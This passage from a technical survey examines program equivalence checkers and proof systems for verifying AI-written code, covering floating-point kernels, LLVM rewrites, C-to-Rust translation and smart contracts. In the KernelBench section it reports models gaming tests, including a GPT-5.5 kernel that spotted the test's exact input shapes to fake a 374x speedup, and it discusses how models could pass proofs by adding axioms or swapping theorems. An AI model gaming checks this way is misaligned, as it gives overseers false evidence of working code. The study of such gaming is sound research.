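Numbering the calls fixes this example but produces false alarms elsewhere. Two correct programs for shuffling a pack of cards can turn the same random numbers into different orders, even though each makes every order equally likely. To accept one in place of the other, a checker would have to prove that both produce each order with the same probability, which is a different problem from proving that their outputs match when given the same random numbers.

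### Models of files and failures

A model is a small program that imitates the outside system and takes its place. KLEE's model has about 2,500 lines of C and covers roughly 40 system calls, the requests that a program makes to the operating system. Cadar and colleagues modelled these calls rather than the much larger set of C library functions, and ran a real library on top of the model. The unknown part of the modelled file system is one directory with a fixed number of files of a fixed size.

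The function remove, which deletes a file or directory, shows why modelling the file system can be worth the work. Newlib's version makes only the system call that deletes files. The uClibc version first tries the call that deletes directories, and if that fails, it makes the same call as Newlib's. A checker that requires identical calls would report a difference for every ordinary file. Ramos and Engler used a model of the file system and found the real difference, that Newlib's version can't delete a directory.

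The check can miss differences that appear only under conditions its model of the outside system leaves out. Suppose a reference program tries a failed write up to three times and the candidate tries only twice. They behave differently when the first two attempts fail and the third would succeed. KLEE can simulate failures, but its usual setting allows at most one failed call on each path. Both programs recover from one failure, so the check would pass. Allowing a second failure would catch the error, but KLEE would have more paths to explore.

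Programs that use databases, payment services or cloud storage would need models of those too, and somebody has to keep each model consistent with the real system. An error in a model can hide a bug in the candidate, because both programs run against the same wrong behaviour.

### Recorded answers

A team can avoid writing a model by recording and replaying calls. It runs the reference program against the real system, stores each request and answer, and gives the stored answers to the candidate. This covers only what happened during the recording. Cadar and colleagues make a similar criticism of earlier tools that passed outside calls to the real system with fixed arguments, because each call shows only one of the system's possible behaviors.

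Another problem arises when a candidate makes a request that isn't in the recording. Suppose the reference program reads the clock once and uses that reading for both the date and the time of an order, while the candidate reads the clock separately for each. The recording has only one reading, so the replay tool must either stop or return the same reading twice. If it returns the same reading, the programs agree. In real use, midnight could fall between the candidate's two readings, giving the order the old date and the new time, so that it appears almost 24 hours early.

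Symbolic execution can cover this case by treating each reading as an unknown number that is at least as large as the one before. The solver can then choose readings on either side of midnight.

### Effects left out of the claim

The remaining choice is to compare only some effects. In the Unix experiment, KLEE compared only what the programs printed, so a version that printed the right text but deleted the wrong file would have passed. In their work on patches, Ramos and Engler did not look for differences in the arguments of system calls or for errors involving threads (parts of a program that run at the same time). Such limits are acceptable if the checker reports them with its verdict. If the training process receives only the verdict "equivalent", it would reward a model for code that charges a customer twice, as long as the code returned the same confirmation.

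Checkers often leave out threads because the number of possible orders for their steps grows so quickly. Two threads with ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and each order may have many paths. Suppose the reference program adds 1 to a shared counter while holding a lock, which makes other threads wait, and the candidate removes the lock to save time. When two threads run the candidate, both can read 5 and write 6, so the counter loses one addition. A check of one call at a time can't find this error because the two versions do the same thing when run alone.

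UC-KLEE can find some simpler locking mistakes. One BIND patch moved a lock to an earlier line, so an existing error path now left the function without unlocking. UC-KLEE found that cleanup code on this path tried to take the same lock again, which made the program stop with an error.

### How much code remains unchecked

Ramos and Engler's 2011 work gives the most detailed count, from four library comparisons totaling 1,590 function checks. UC-KLEE explored all paths without finding a difference in 52% of the checks, ran out of time in 14% and hit one of its limits in 25%. The most frequent limit was a call to outside code with arguments that depended on the unknown input, which stopped at least one path in 206 checks. Assembly instructions inside C code did so in 141 checks, and calls to missing routines in 17. These figures count some functions several times because the comparisons use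 overlapping code.

A C library is unlike typical application code. It contains more assembly, but its functions are short and seldom use a network or a database. Alive2 did worse on complete programs, where it could not fully model 53% of the changed functions. Both tools have probably improved since. Neither count includes web services or business software, and there appears to be no comparable measurement for them. Kachroo and colleagues list incomplete repositories, obsolete runtimes and proprietary libraries among the settings where symbolic methods often fail. Their assessment agent returns "unclear" when a predicted difference depends on an unresolved fact about the environment.

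How a team writes its code affects how much of it a checker can handle. A function that loads an order, calculates the total and charges a card is hard to check as a whole. If a separate function takes the order and returns the total, a checker can compare two versions of that function without modelling the database or the payment service. Tests can then cover the smaller amount of code that loads the order and charges the card. Someone also has to check the change that splits an existing function, but this is usually simple because the outside calls stay in the same order with the same arguments.

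## Floating-point code

Even a function that only does arithmetic can be hard to check if it uses floating-point numbers. A 32-bit floating-point number stores 24 significant binary digits and an exponent that sets the scale. This gives a huge range, but the gaps between neighbouring numbers widen as the numbers grow. Near 100,000,000 the gap is 8, so a computer rounds 100,000,001 back to 100,000,000. The order of operations then changes the answer:

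```
(100000000 + 1) - 100000000  =  0
(100000000 - 100000000) + 1  =  1
```

On paper, both calculations equal 1.

Most useful numerical optimizations reorder arithmetic. To add a million numbers on a graphics processor (GPU), a simple program adds them one at a time, while a fast one splits them among many threads and then adds the partial totals. Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* that the output of optimized kernels (programs that run on a GPU) almost never matches the original's bit for bit. Many compilers also have a "fast math" setting that relaxes IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic, to allow reordering and looser treatment of special values. *Towards Verified Compilation of Floating-point Optimization in Scientific Computing Programs* (2025) describes an effort to prove such optimizations correct for LLVM code.

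A checker that insists on identical bits therefore rejects much good code. The usual alternative is to accept any output within a tolerance, for example:

|candidate − reference| ≤ 0.001 + 0.001 × |reference|

This lets in bad code. A program that always returns 0 passes whenever the right answers are below 0.001. Proofs over real numbers and proved error bounds lie between these two standards:

| Standard | What acceptance means | What rejection may mean |
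|---|---|---|
| Identical bits | Same output on every allowed input, if the hardware follows the modelled arithmetic | A fault, or only different rounding |
| Equal over the real numbers | Both programs compute the same formula, ignoring rounding and overflow | The formulas differ |
| Proved error bound | The outputs never differ by more than a stated amount | A large difference, or an estimate that is too pessimistic |
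| Tests within a tolerance | The outputs were close on the inputs tried | A fault, or more rounding error than the tolerance allows |

### Identical bits

In 2016, two teams extended Alive, the predecessor of Alive2, to floating-point code. *LifeJacket* relied on floating-point support that the solver Z3 had gained less than a year earlier. The tool verified 43 LLVM optimizations and found eight incorrect ones, including three that nobody had reported. *Alive-FP*, by Menendez, Nagarakatte and Gupta, presents a similar tool for small rewrites that keep every bit of the result the same. Some of these rewrites are correct only if a compiler setting rules out special values, such as infinity or NaN ("not a number", the result of dividing 0 by 0). Alive-FP cannot prove that reordering a sum is correct, because reordering can change the result's bits.

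Special values make even simple rewrites risky. Floating-point arithmetic has a positive and a negative zero, and −0 + 0 gives +0. Replacing x + 0 with x is therefore wrong when x is −0. The error becomes visible if the program later divides 1 by the result, because the original code gives infinity and the rewritten code gives minus infinity.

Popov (2024), in *[llvm] InstSimplify*, shows Alive2 rejecting a similar change. The original code returned y if x was 1, and y × x otherwise. The new code always returned y × x, which gives the same result for ordinary numbers because multiplying by 1 doesn't change them. In Alive2's counterexample, y was a kind of NaN that the original code returned unchanged, while the multiplication could return a NaN with a different sign bit, a difference that would affect few programs.

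Exact reasoning also gives the solver more work. To add two floating-point numbers, a circuit has to shift one of them by an unknown amount to line up their digits, add them, shift the result back and round it. Multiplying two 32-bit floating-point numbers takes all 576 one-bit products of their 24-digit parts, because even the lowest digits can affect rounding. A 32-bit integer multiplication takes 528. Each entry in the product of two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices needs 4,096 floating-point multiplications, or about 2.4 million one-bit products, before any additions.

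A proof that a floating-point rewrite is correct holds only on processors that follow the arithmetic the proof assumes. When another tool in the Alive family reported that one such rewrite was correct, escha (2016), in *Implementing a proposed InstCombine optimization*, warned that not every processor does.

### Proved error bounds

If nothing overflows or becomes too small to represent, one addition changes the exact result by at most a fraction u = 2^−24, or about 0.00000006. For a sum of n numbers, added in any order, this gives approximately:

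error ≤ (n − 1) × u × (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|)

Two versions that add the same numbers in different orders therefore differ by at most twice this bound. In the example with 100,000,000, the bound is about 24, although the actual error is at most 1. For a million positive numbers, the bound is about 6% of their sum. In practice, rounding errors partly cancel, so the combined error typically grows more like the square root of n, which gives about 0.006%.

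A check that allowed differences of 6% would also accept many wrong programs. Driscoll and colleagues reject error bounds for GPU kernels because contrived inputs make the worst-case error huge. Such bounds are more useful for short calculations on inputs with known limits.

### Tests within a tolerance

*KernelBench* (2025) introduced the benchmark that most work on AI-written GPU kernels uses. The benchmark has 250 tasks, each a program written with the machine-learning library PyTorch. A model has to write a faster kernel that gives the same results. On average, models from early 2025 beat PyTorch on fewer than 20% of tasks.

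The standard test draws its inputs from values between 0 and 1. One task is ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the rest unchanged. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes how GPT-5.5 exploited the test. Its kernel checked whether the input had the exact dimensions used in the test and, if so, returned it unchanged. This passed because no test input was negative, and the measured speedup was 374 times. For any other dimensions, the kernel computed ReLU properly, so tests with new dimensions but the same range of values would have missed the shortcut.

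Zhang and colleagues added three sets of inputs with the same dimensions as the originals, but with the values tripled, divided by 100 or reversed in sign. On 35 of the 250 problems (14%), at least one of seven models wrote a kernel that passed the standard test but failed the expanded one.

Some of the failures were numerical mistakes. One GPT-5.5 kernel computed a variance, which measures how spread out numbers are, with this formula:

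variance = mean of x² − (mean of x)²

The formula is correct in exact arithmetic, but it subtracts two nearly equal numbers. The variance of 10,000 and 10,002 is 1, but 32-bit arithmetic rounds both terms to 100,020,000 and returns 0. The kernel's error was below 0.0001 on the standard inputs but reached 0.236 on the tripled inputs.

Other wrong kernels passed all four sets. In one task, the program compares predictions with targets and averages the errors over about a billion entries. A kernel by Kimi K2.6 matched each prediction with the wrong target. All the values were random, so the average hardly changed.

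Zhang and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 to judge the 453 kernels that passed the wider tests and still beat PyTorch. Both models flagged the same six. After reading those six, the researchers cleared two and counted four as cheating. Claude alone flagged eight others, which the researchers describe as using incorrect algebra whose results stayed within the tolerance.

The judges made mistakes too. One of the four kernels computes the running product of a row of numbers and stops once it is exactly 0, leaving the remaining outputs at 0. Claude's objection, that this gives wrong answers when the inputs are 1 or more, was incorrect. Zero times any finite number is zero, so the kernel gives a wrong value only if an infinity or a NaN comes later in the row. Otherwise, it can only get the sign of a zero wrong.

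Changing the tolerance does not solve the problem. KernelBench's default is 0.0001, and Zhang and colleagues raised it to 0.001 because adding numbers in a different order can push a correct kernel's error above 0.0001. They estimate a typical error of 0.00012 for a sum of a million numbers, but they used twice the correct unit roundoff (u), so the figure should be about 0.00006. The error from several such sums in a row could still exceed 0.0001. GPT-5.5 solved 99% of single-operation problems with the looser tolerance and 83% with the stricter one. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to rounding in large sums, so the stricter tolerance probably rejected many correct kernels.

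### Equality over the real numbers

VOLTA, the checker by Driscoll and colleagues, treats every value as a real number with unlimited precision. Reordering a sum therefore doesn't change its result, and a proof shows that two kernels compute the same formula.

The checker also has to account for the order in which threads run. A GPU divides a kernel's threads into blocks, and the threads in a block share memory but run in no fixed order. A barrier makes threads wait for each other. Two threads have a data race if they use the same memory location, at least one writes to it, and no barrier separates the accesses. The result can then depend on which thread goes first.

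VOLTA uses symbolic execution. It runs each thread in turn on unknown inputs until the thread reaches a barrier, and records every read and write. If two accesses conflict, it reports a race. If every thread is waiting and none can continue, it reports a deadlock. Otherwise it produces an expression for each output.

This explores only one of the many possible orders, but Driscoll and colleagues prove that if a run in one order finishes without a race or a deadlock, every other order gives the same expressions. This is because neighbouring steps from different threads can swap places without changing the result unless they conflict, and such swaps can turn any order into any other. The team checked the main step of the proof in Agda, a proof assistant.

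The theorem requires every thread to follow the same steps whatever the data. VOLTA therefore needs the number of threads, the size of every array, every memory address and the outcome of every branch in advance. Many machine-learning kernels meet these conditions because programmers write them for fixed sizes. Sorting doesn't, because its steps depend on the values being sorted. VOLTA reports an error for such programs. It also doesn't support square roots or trigonometric functions.

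Driscoll and colleagues illustrate the method with softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. For two numbers a and b, the first share is:

reference: e^a / (e^a + e^b)

candidate: e^(a−m) / (e^(a−m) + e^(b−m)), where m is the larger of a and b

Multiplying the top and bottom of the candidate by e^m gives the reference program. The paper's candidate is more complicated because it reads the list once and rescales its running total whenever it finds a new maximum. FlashAttention, a widely used method for speeding up language models, computes softmax this way.

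To compare two such expressions, VOLTA multiplies out the fractions and subtracts one side from the other. Leaving aside maximums, which it simplifies separately, the result has this form:

p₁e^(h₁) + p₂e^(h₂) + … + pₖe^(hₖ)

Each p and h is a polynomial in the inputs. VOLTA first merges terms whose exponents differ only by a constant. Driscoll and colleagues prove that, after this merging, the sum is zero for all inputs only if every p is zero, so the checker just has to compare coefficients. Z3 could not settle the same question for the three FlashAttention kernels, even when the team gave it the rule e^x × e^y = e^(x+y).

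VOLTA took less than three minutes on every pair:

| Optimized kernels | Written by | Result | Time for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of 128 numbers, six versions | NVIDIA tutorial | Three proved, three rejected for data races | Under 0.01 seconds |
| Matrix multiplication, six versions | Online tutorial | All proved | 121 to 129 seconds |
| FlashAttention, three versions | People | All proved | 158 to 163 seconds |
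| Matrix multiplication, three versions | Claude Code | All proved | 42 to 53 seconds |
| Image convolution | Language model, after 13 rounds | Proved | 46 seconds |
| Matrix multiplication, three sizes | TileLang compiler | All proved | 4 to 79 seconds |

The three rejected sums come from a well-known tutorial. They rely on groups of 32 threads executing in lockstep, which NVIDIA's hardware once guaranteed but no longer does.

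In these proofs, VOLTA compares only the first block of threads in each kernel and assumes that the other blocks behave the same way. A kernel with a mistake only in its last block, which arrays often don't fill exactly, would pass.

Equality over the real numbers also hides numerical faults. If both inputs to softmax are 100, the simple version computes e^100, which overflows to infinity in 32-bit floating point, and dividing infinity by infinity gives NaN. The version that subtracts the maximum correctly returns 0.5. VOLTA proves the two equivalent whichever is the reference program, so it would let a model replace the safe version with the unsafe one. It would accept the unstable variance formula too. VOLTA also assumes that converting a number to a shorter format leaves it unchanged, so a model rewarded for speed could do 32-bit work in 16 bits without failing the check.

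On the other hand, a real-number check catches wrong formulas that tolerances hide, such as the kernel that matched predictions with the wrong targets. A checker from Gimlet Labs compares PyTorch programs with kernels that have no loops. *Tensor Algebra Equivalence Checker* (Taneja and St. John, 2026) reports that the checker proved 16 optimized kernels from KernelBench's single-operation tasks equivalent to their PyTorch programs and found two bugs in kernels that had passed numerical tests. One bug was a constant with too few digits, which caused an error about a hundredth of a typical tolerance.

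### Connecting the formula to the code

VOLTA derives its expressions directly from the kernel's low-level code. *ProofWright* (Chatterjee, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2025) instead uses language models to write part of the argument. It converts the PyTorch program into a formal definition. A model then writes a formula for the kernel, proves in the proof assistant Rocq that the formula matches the definition, and adds the formula to the kernel as an annotation. The verifier VerCors checks the kernel against the annotation.

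VerCors also checks that code is memory-safe and free of data races by giving threads permissions. A thread needs full permission to write to a memory location and any fraction of it to read, and the fractions for one location can never add up to more than 1. Two threads therefore can't write to the same location at once.

On 100 single-operation KernelBench tasks, ProofWright proved 74 kernels free of data races and illegal memory accesses, but only 14 equivalent to their PyTorch programs. In those 14, each thread computes one output. ProofWright could not prove equivalence for kernels in which threads combine their results, such as sums. It took about three minutes per kernel on average.

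The definitions use integers or real numbers, so these proofs also don't account for overflow. For instance, one Rocq proof shows that ReLU equals (x + |x|) / 2. If x is 2 × 10^38, the sum exceeds the largest 32-bit floating-point number, about 3.4 × 10^38, and the formula returns infinity.

No proof covers the step from the proved formula to the annotation. A language model writes the annotation, and Chatterjee and colleagues compared the results with the formulas by hand. The kernel and annotation printed in their paper for this example both use x + |x|/2, which gives 3 for x = 2, where ReLU gives 2. This may be only a misprint, but VerCors would accept the pair because the kernel matches its annotation.

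### Proofs over 32-bit floating-point numbers

*Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (Browne, Lee and Salvi, October 2026) presents a system that avoids both weaknesses. The system uses ordinary programs, not a language model, to translate the PyTorch program and the kernel into the proof assistant Lean, and its proofs use 32-bit floating-point arithmetic.

The translated kernel runs one step at a time, which is valid only if the original has no data races. VerCors checks for data races separately. An SMT solver tries to prove equivalence first, and if it fails, a language model can write a proof in Lean.

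Exponentials need special treatment because IEEE 754 does not require them to round in one fixed way. Browne and colleagues represent the exponential as an unknown function that appears in both programs. For example, a proof about 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) succeeds if both programs apply this function to −x and then do the same arithmetic. The proof holds whatever values the function returns, provided both programs run with the same exponential. Treating the exponential as unknown also blocks rewrites that are valid for real numbers but not for floating-point numbers. One such rewrite replaces e^x / (1 + e^x) with 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). At x = 100, the first expression gives NaN and the second gives 1.

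Browne and colleagues tested the system on 30 KernelBench problems that their translators could handle. Each model had up to five rounds per problem to write a kernel and prove it correct, with feedback after each failure.

| Kind of problem | Problems | GPT-5.6 Terra: equivalent | Safe | Both | Claude Opus 5: equivalent | Safe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One input per output | 11 | 6 | 11 | 6 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
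| Matrix multiplication | 8 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Matrix multiplication plus other steps | 7 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Softmax and norms | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| All | 30 | 18 | 23 | 11 | 30 | 23 | 22 |

Only the "both" columns describe complete proofs, because equivalence without safety covers just the step-by-step translation. Each model had only one run, so small differences could be due to chance. A round took about five to six minutes on average, which is too slow to score hundreds of candidates at every training step without many machines.

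The system found faults that would not show up if the code were checked over the real numbers. Claude wrote a version of ReLU that returned −0 for an input of −0, where the specification gives +0. GPT-5.6 Terra used a faster, less accurate exponential in one kernel and switched back after the proof failed. Its softmax kernel computed the maximum with a library routine that ignores NaN, while PyTorch's maximum returns NaN if any input is NaN. The check rejected this kernel in all five rounds. This fault could matter in practice, since a NaN is often a sign that an earlier calculation went wrong.

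The check also rejected correct code. After several failures on −0, Claude wrote a version of ReLU that matched the specification on every input, but the solver could not prove the match, so Claude had to rewrite the comparison. A reward that treated this undecided result as an error would have taught the model to favor code the solver can verify over other correct code.

The system's success on matrix multiplication depends on a specification that fixes the order in which a kernel adds the products, so a kernel that divides the sum among threads would not meet it. Browne and colleagues say they were not trying to produce fast kernels. PyTorch's library probably adds in a different order too, so even a kernel proved to meet the specification may not match PyTorch's output bit for bit.

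A team that needs speed could therefore split the proof in two. It could write a second reference program that adds in the faster order, prove that both programs compute the same formula over the real numbers, and then require the kernel to match the second program bit for bit. Neither proof would show that the new order is accurate enough. The team would still need to test accuracy on large, small and nearly equal values, preferably against a higher-precision calculation.

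## Letting a language model write the equivalence proof

In the GPU system by Browne and colleagues, a language model could write a Lean proof when the SMT solver failed. Other systems now have the model do most of the proof work. The model doesn't decide whether its proof is correct, so this isn't a return to learned judgement.

### An untrusted prover and a trusted kernel

People use proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq to state and prove theorems in a formal language. A small program called the proof kernel checks that every step of a finished proof follows from axioms or earlier steps by fixed rules. The check is the same whether a person or a language model wrote the proof.

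As long as the kernel is correct, a bad proposal wastes time but can't get a false theorem accepted. Suppose a model has to prove that the loop adding the numbers from 0 to n − 1 is correct, and it proposes the invariant s = i(i + 1)/2 instead of s = i(i − 1)/2. This holds at the start, when s and i are both 0, but after one pass s is still 0 and i is 1, so the formula gives 1. The proof fails at that step, and the model can use the error message to try again.

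A model that writes both the theorem and the proof could prove something true but useless, because the proof kernel doesn't check whether the theorem is the one somebody needed. *LARK* (2026), a system for checking AI-written GPU programs, therefore sets the theorem before the program arrives. A mistake by the model can then make a proof fail, but it can't produce a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

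Requiring a proof is much stricter than asking for a verdict. *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (Wang, Miltner and Chen, 2026) tested five models on 200 pairs of small equivalent programs. The models were right 91% of the time when they only had to give a verdict with reasons, but just 56% of their first attempts passed when they had to write a proof that software could check.

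In one case, Claude Opus 5.5 correctly judged two versions of a fractal-drawing program equivalent, but part of its argument was false. It claimed that x and y each had the same value in both programs at the start of every outer-loop pass. One program resets them at the end of each pixel and the other at the start of the next, so at the start of a pass x can be 0 in one program and 5 in the other. When Opus had to write a checkable proof, it supplied an invariant that covered this case.

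When the models received error reports from the checker, the share of accepted proofs rose from 56% to 80%, and from 54.5% to 97.5% for Opus. The models also judged individual claims from their proofs, which is an easier task, and their judgments matched an SMT solver's on 98.8% of the claims. But they accepted 27 (6.6%) of the 411 claims that the solver refuted. The experiment included only equivalent pairs, so a model that always answered "equivalent" would have gotten every verdict right. The solver also unrolled loops only up to a bound, so an accepted proof is weaker than one checked entirely by a proof kernel.

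### How Trivet divides the work

Trivet, which Liao and colleagues presented in September 2026, checks LLVM transformations. An ordinary program, with no language model involved, translates the old and new functions into Lean and generates the theorem that the new one refines the old one. It also writes a skeleton of the proof, with holes for the model to fill. One of their examples, in unsigned 64-bit arithmetic, replaces a loop with a division:

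```
reference(n, a, b):  assume a * b does not overflow and is not 0
                     x = n / a
                     q = 0
                     while x >= b:
                         x = x - b
                         q = q + 1
                     return q

candidate(n, a, b):  return n / (a * b)
```

For n = 100, a = 3 and b = 4, the reference program starts with x = 33 and can subtract 4 eight times. The candidate divides 100 by 12 and also returns 8.

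The skeleton splits the proof into cases according to where undefined behaviour can occur. Trivet automatically closes the cases in which refinement lets the candidate do anything, such as inputs that break the assumption in the first line. For the remaining inputs, the model has to show that the candidate's multiplication doesn't overflow and that it never divides by zero. It also has to supply a loop invariant and prove that it works. Writing "div" for division that rounds down, the model's main invariant is:

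q + (x div b) = n div (a × b)

Each pass lowers x div b by 1 and raises q by 1, so their sum stays the same. After three passes in the example, q is 3 and x is 21, so x div b is 5 and the sum is 8. The loop stops when x is less than b, so x div b is then 0 and q equals the candidate's result. For functions without loops, the model only has to prove that the results are equal and that the candidate adds no undefined behaviour.

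While one copy of the model works on the proof, another looks for a counterexample, proposing only concrete numbers. A fixed program runs both functions on those numbers and, if refinement fails, builds a Lean proof of the failure. The model gets five attempts. The first accepted proof from either side determines the verdict, and Trivet stops the other side.

Trivet accepts a refinement proof under four conditions:

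- Lean's kernel accepts the completed proof;
- the proof has no "sorry" or "admit", which are placeholders for missing steps;
- the proof relies only on Lean's standard axioms;
- the two functions and the theorem are exactly as Trivet generated them.

Without the last two conditions, a model could add the desired result as an axiom or replace the theorem with a trivially true one.

### Results on 148 transformations

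Using OpenAI's gpt-5.5, Trivet settled 147 of 148 transformations, proving all 74 correct ones and refuting 73 of the 74 incorrect ones. Stronger models have appeared since.

The unsettled case replaced a loop that adds x to a total n times with the product x × n. The two agree for all ordinary numbers. But if n is 0 and x is poison, the loop never uses x and returns 0, while the multiplication returns poison. The model used up its five attempts in about five minutes without finding this input.

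The skeleton saved a lot of time and money. Liao and colleagues also asked the model to write complete Lean proofs without it:

| Task | Cases | Solved with skeleton | Solved without | Mean minutes, with and without | Mean cost, with and without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prove, no loop | 60 | 60 | 47 | 12 and 51 | $1.47 and $13.23 |
| Refute, no loop | 60 | 60 | 49 | 1 and 15 | $0.08 and $3.15 |
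| Prove, with loop | 14 | 14 | 12 | 25 and 49 | $2.93 and $12.70 |
| Refute, with loop | 14 | 13 | 13 | 2 and 13 | $0.24 and $2.29 |

The times and costs cover only cases that the model solved both ways.

Alive2 proved 20 of the 30 correct loop-free transformations with fixed integer widths, and Trivet proved all 30. Trivet took a median of almost eight minutes on the 15 that Alive2 proved in less than a second each, and just over eight minutes on the 15 chosen because they were hard for Alive2. A practical system would probably run Alive2 on each transformation for a few seconds first and use a language model only for those it leaves unresolved.

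Trivet also proved 30 transformations for every permitted integer width at once, which Alive2 can't do. But it supports only integer operations, without memory or floating point. Both functions must be straight-line code, except that the old one may contain one simple loop that the new one removes. Proofs about other loops would need different skeletons.

### Translating C to Rust

In November, Kim, Ryu and Hong (2026) presented a system for a broader kind of code in *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof*. Their tool, R2C2, checks Rust programs that language models have translated from C. It compiles both programs to LLVM's intermediate representation, and AI agents write refinement proofs in Rocq.

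The two languages often store the same data differently. A C program may keep numbers in an array on the stack, while the Rust version keeps them in a Vec, a structure that points to an array elsewhere in memory. R2C2 relates both to the same abstract list. It also describes library functions by their effect on that list, so the proof can treat a function such as sorting as one operation instead of following every change in memory.

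R2C2 proved 486 of 519 translations correct without limiting the number of loop iterations, found three incorrect, and left 30 unsettled. With gpt-6.1-sol, a check took an average of 23.3 minutes and cost $2.91. Stronger models proved complex programs faster but cost more. So far, R2C2 handles only programs with a single public function.

### Proofs for whole smart contracts

Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou go beyond single functions with EquiVM (first posted in July 2026, revised in October). It checks smart contracts, which are programs on the Ethereum blockchain that hold and transfer money. Ethereum runs them as bytecode, low-level code that a compiler produces. An agent writes a Lean proof that the bytecode refines a readable description of the contract.

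A script drafts this description from the source code. An agent then completes it and compares it with the bytecode on more than a thousand random inputs. This stage took one to five hours for the seven contracts with measurements. Most of the mistakes it caught concerned the order of the contract's checks.

To write the proof, the agent follows the bytecode one instruction at a time, using a library with a proved fact for each instruction. This is symbolic execution inside Lean, with loop invariants where needed. Agents completed proofs for 35 contracts without changing their source or bytecode. Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou give detailed figures for nine, all proved with gpt-6-astra, which newer models have since overtaken:

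| Contract | Lines of source | Proof time | Human inputs | Output tokens (millions) | Minutes to check the finished proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attester | 112 | 6 h 9 min | 2 | 0.5 | 4 |
| LlamaLend Vault | 397 | 9 h 16 min | 1 | 0.8 | 7 |
| Morpho Blue | 503 | 14 h 11 min | 1 | 1.4 | 16 |
| Safe | 657 | 18 h 14 min | 2 | 1.4 | 11 |
| EAS | 715 | 22 h 10 min | 2 | 2.5 | 16 |
| Comet | 891 | 25 h 40 min | 6 | 2.4 | 33 |
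| Uniswap v4 PoolManager | 2,038 | 27 h 9 min | 1 | 3.4 | 21 |
| Uniswap v3 Pool | 1,611 | 30 h 17 min | 1 | 3.7 | 46 |
| MetaMorpho | 1,305 | 34 h 30 min | 5 | 3.7 | 15 |

Four contracts needed only the initial prompt. The nine proofs used about 20 million output tokens, 95 million new input tokens and 3.8 billion tokens of repeated input. The evaluation ran on two $200 subscriptions within one month. Paying per token would probably have cost far more.

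Some of the human inputs changed the theorem. After 21 hours on Comet, the agent reported that the theorem was false for calls with an enormous amount of gas, the fee that limits how long a contract can run, because the bytecode would reach a memory limit that the description doesn't have. Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou restricted the theorem to amounts below 8.9 × 10^15, a bound millions of times higher than any block allows. The exclusion is harmless, but a person had to check that. Four of the nine theorems have side conditions, which an agent should not be able to add without approval.

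Repairing a proof usually takes less time than writing one. After small source changes to Safe, the agent repaired the proof in 39 minutes to 1 hour 41 minutes, compared with more than 18 hours for the original. The repair after a change to an optimization setting took 28 minutes. But when the team switched to another compilation method that rewrote most of the bytecode, the repair took 11 hours and required 14 human inputs.

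A team could use repairs like these to check refactoring. If the description stays unchanged and the new bytecode also refines it, both versions match that description in everything the theorem covers.

### Gas, events and unknown contracts

The theorem says that the bytecode and the description must either return the same data and leave every account in the same state, or both cancel the call. It doesn't compare gas, so a new version that costs ten times as much to run can pass. It also doesn't compare events, the log entries that other software reads to track what a contract did. A contract that made a payment but logged the wrong amount would pass.

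A call that runs out of gas always satisfies the theorem. This is reasonable for an ordinary call that had too little gas, because the theorem must also hold when the same call has more. But a contract that looped forever on every call would run out however much gas it had, so it would satisfy every description, as with partial equivalence.

EquiVM treats calls to unknown contracts more precisely than a checker that represents those calls as unknown functions. In the description, an outside call runs whatever bytecode is stored at the other contract's address, under the same formal rules as the contract itself. The theorem covers every possible state of the blockchain, and therefore every contract that could be at that address, including one that changes other accounts. The agent doesn't need the other contract's source code or any guarantee about what it does.

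### Limits of labour and limits of semantics

Several limits from earlier sections now seem to come from a shortage of labour for writing proofs. An SMT solver can fail on equivalences that involve multiplication and division, but these have short algebraic proofs. Loops need invariants, which a model can propose. When two programs store data differently, the proof needs a relation between the two forms, which somebody can define once and reuse.

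Even some proofs about threads are becoming practical. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used Claude Code to write proofs about xv6, a small operating system of 6,657 lines that runs on several processor cores. Their theorem restricts what can appear on the screen when a user types certain commands, whatever order the cores run in and even if the power fails. The proof took 102 days and 1.6 million lines of Rocq. The two researchers designed the overall method, and their prompts contained about three times as much text as their paper. They compared xv6 with a specification rather than with another program, but an equivalence proof for code with threads would need similar methods.

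More labour doesn't help where nobody has formally defined what the code does. EquiVM can handle unknown contracts because Ethereum's rules describe every instruction and every account. Kaashoek and Zeldovich started from an official formal model of RISC-V processors and added models of memory, disks and power failures. The databases and payment services behind a typical web application have no such model. An agent could write one, but people would still have to check it against the real system.

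Someone still has to choose which behaviour must stay the same. R2C2 handles file operations in a case study on an image library. It compares each interaction with the outside world in order, so it would probably reject a translation that combined two writes into one.

### Minutes or hours per proof

Proofs this slow and expensive are hard to fit into training. The first training run of DeepSeek-R1 had 10,400 steps with 512 candidates in each. At Trivet's average of about $1.47 for a loop-free proof, proving them all would cost about $750 a step and $7.8 million for the run. Even if all the proofs in a step ran at the same time, waiting just over 11 minutes per step would add up to more than 80 days. The actual total would be higher, because each step has to wait for its slowest proof and some took 29 minutes.

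Small models are much cheaper, though not much faster. *VERITAS* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna cost less than one cent per theorem on 244 short theorems, but still took about three to five minutes on average. These theorems were not about program equivalence, so the results show only how cheap a simple proof can be.

A trainer can reduce the number of proofs needed by first running tests, which reject most wrong candidates, and then an SMT solver, which settles the easy cases among the rest. The trainer can also require the code-writing model to submit a proof with its code. The trainer then only has to check the proof, but the model still has to generate it. For the Uniswap v3 contract, generating the proof took 3.7 million output tokens and checking it took 46 minutes.

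The same delays matter less in a final review. Ten or 20 minutes is a short wait before merging an important function, and an agent can repair a larger proof overnight. A 30-hour proof is easiest to justify for code like a smart contract, which may control a lot of money and whose bytecode nobody can change after release. An ordinary project that changes several times a day would need to limit such proofs to its most important parts.

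## Using an equivalence verdict as a training reward

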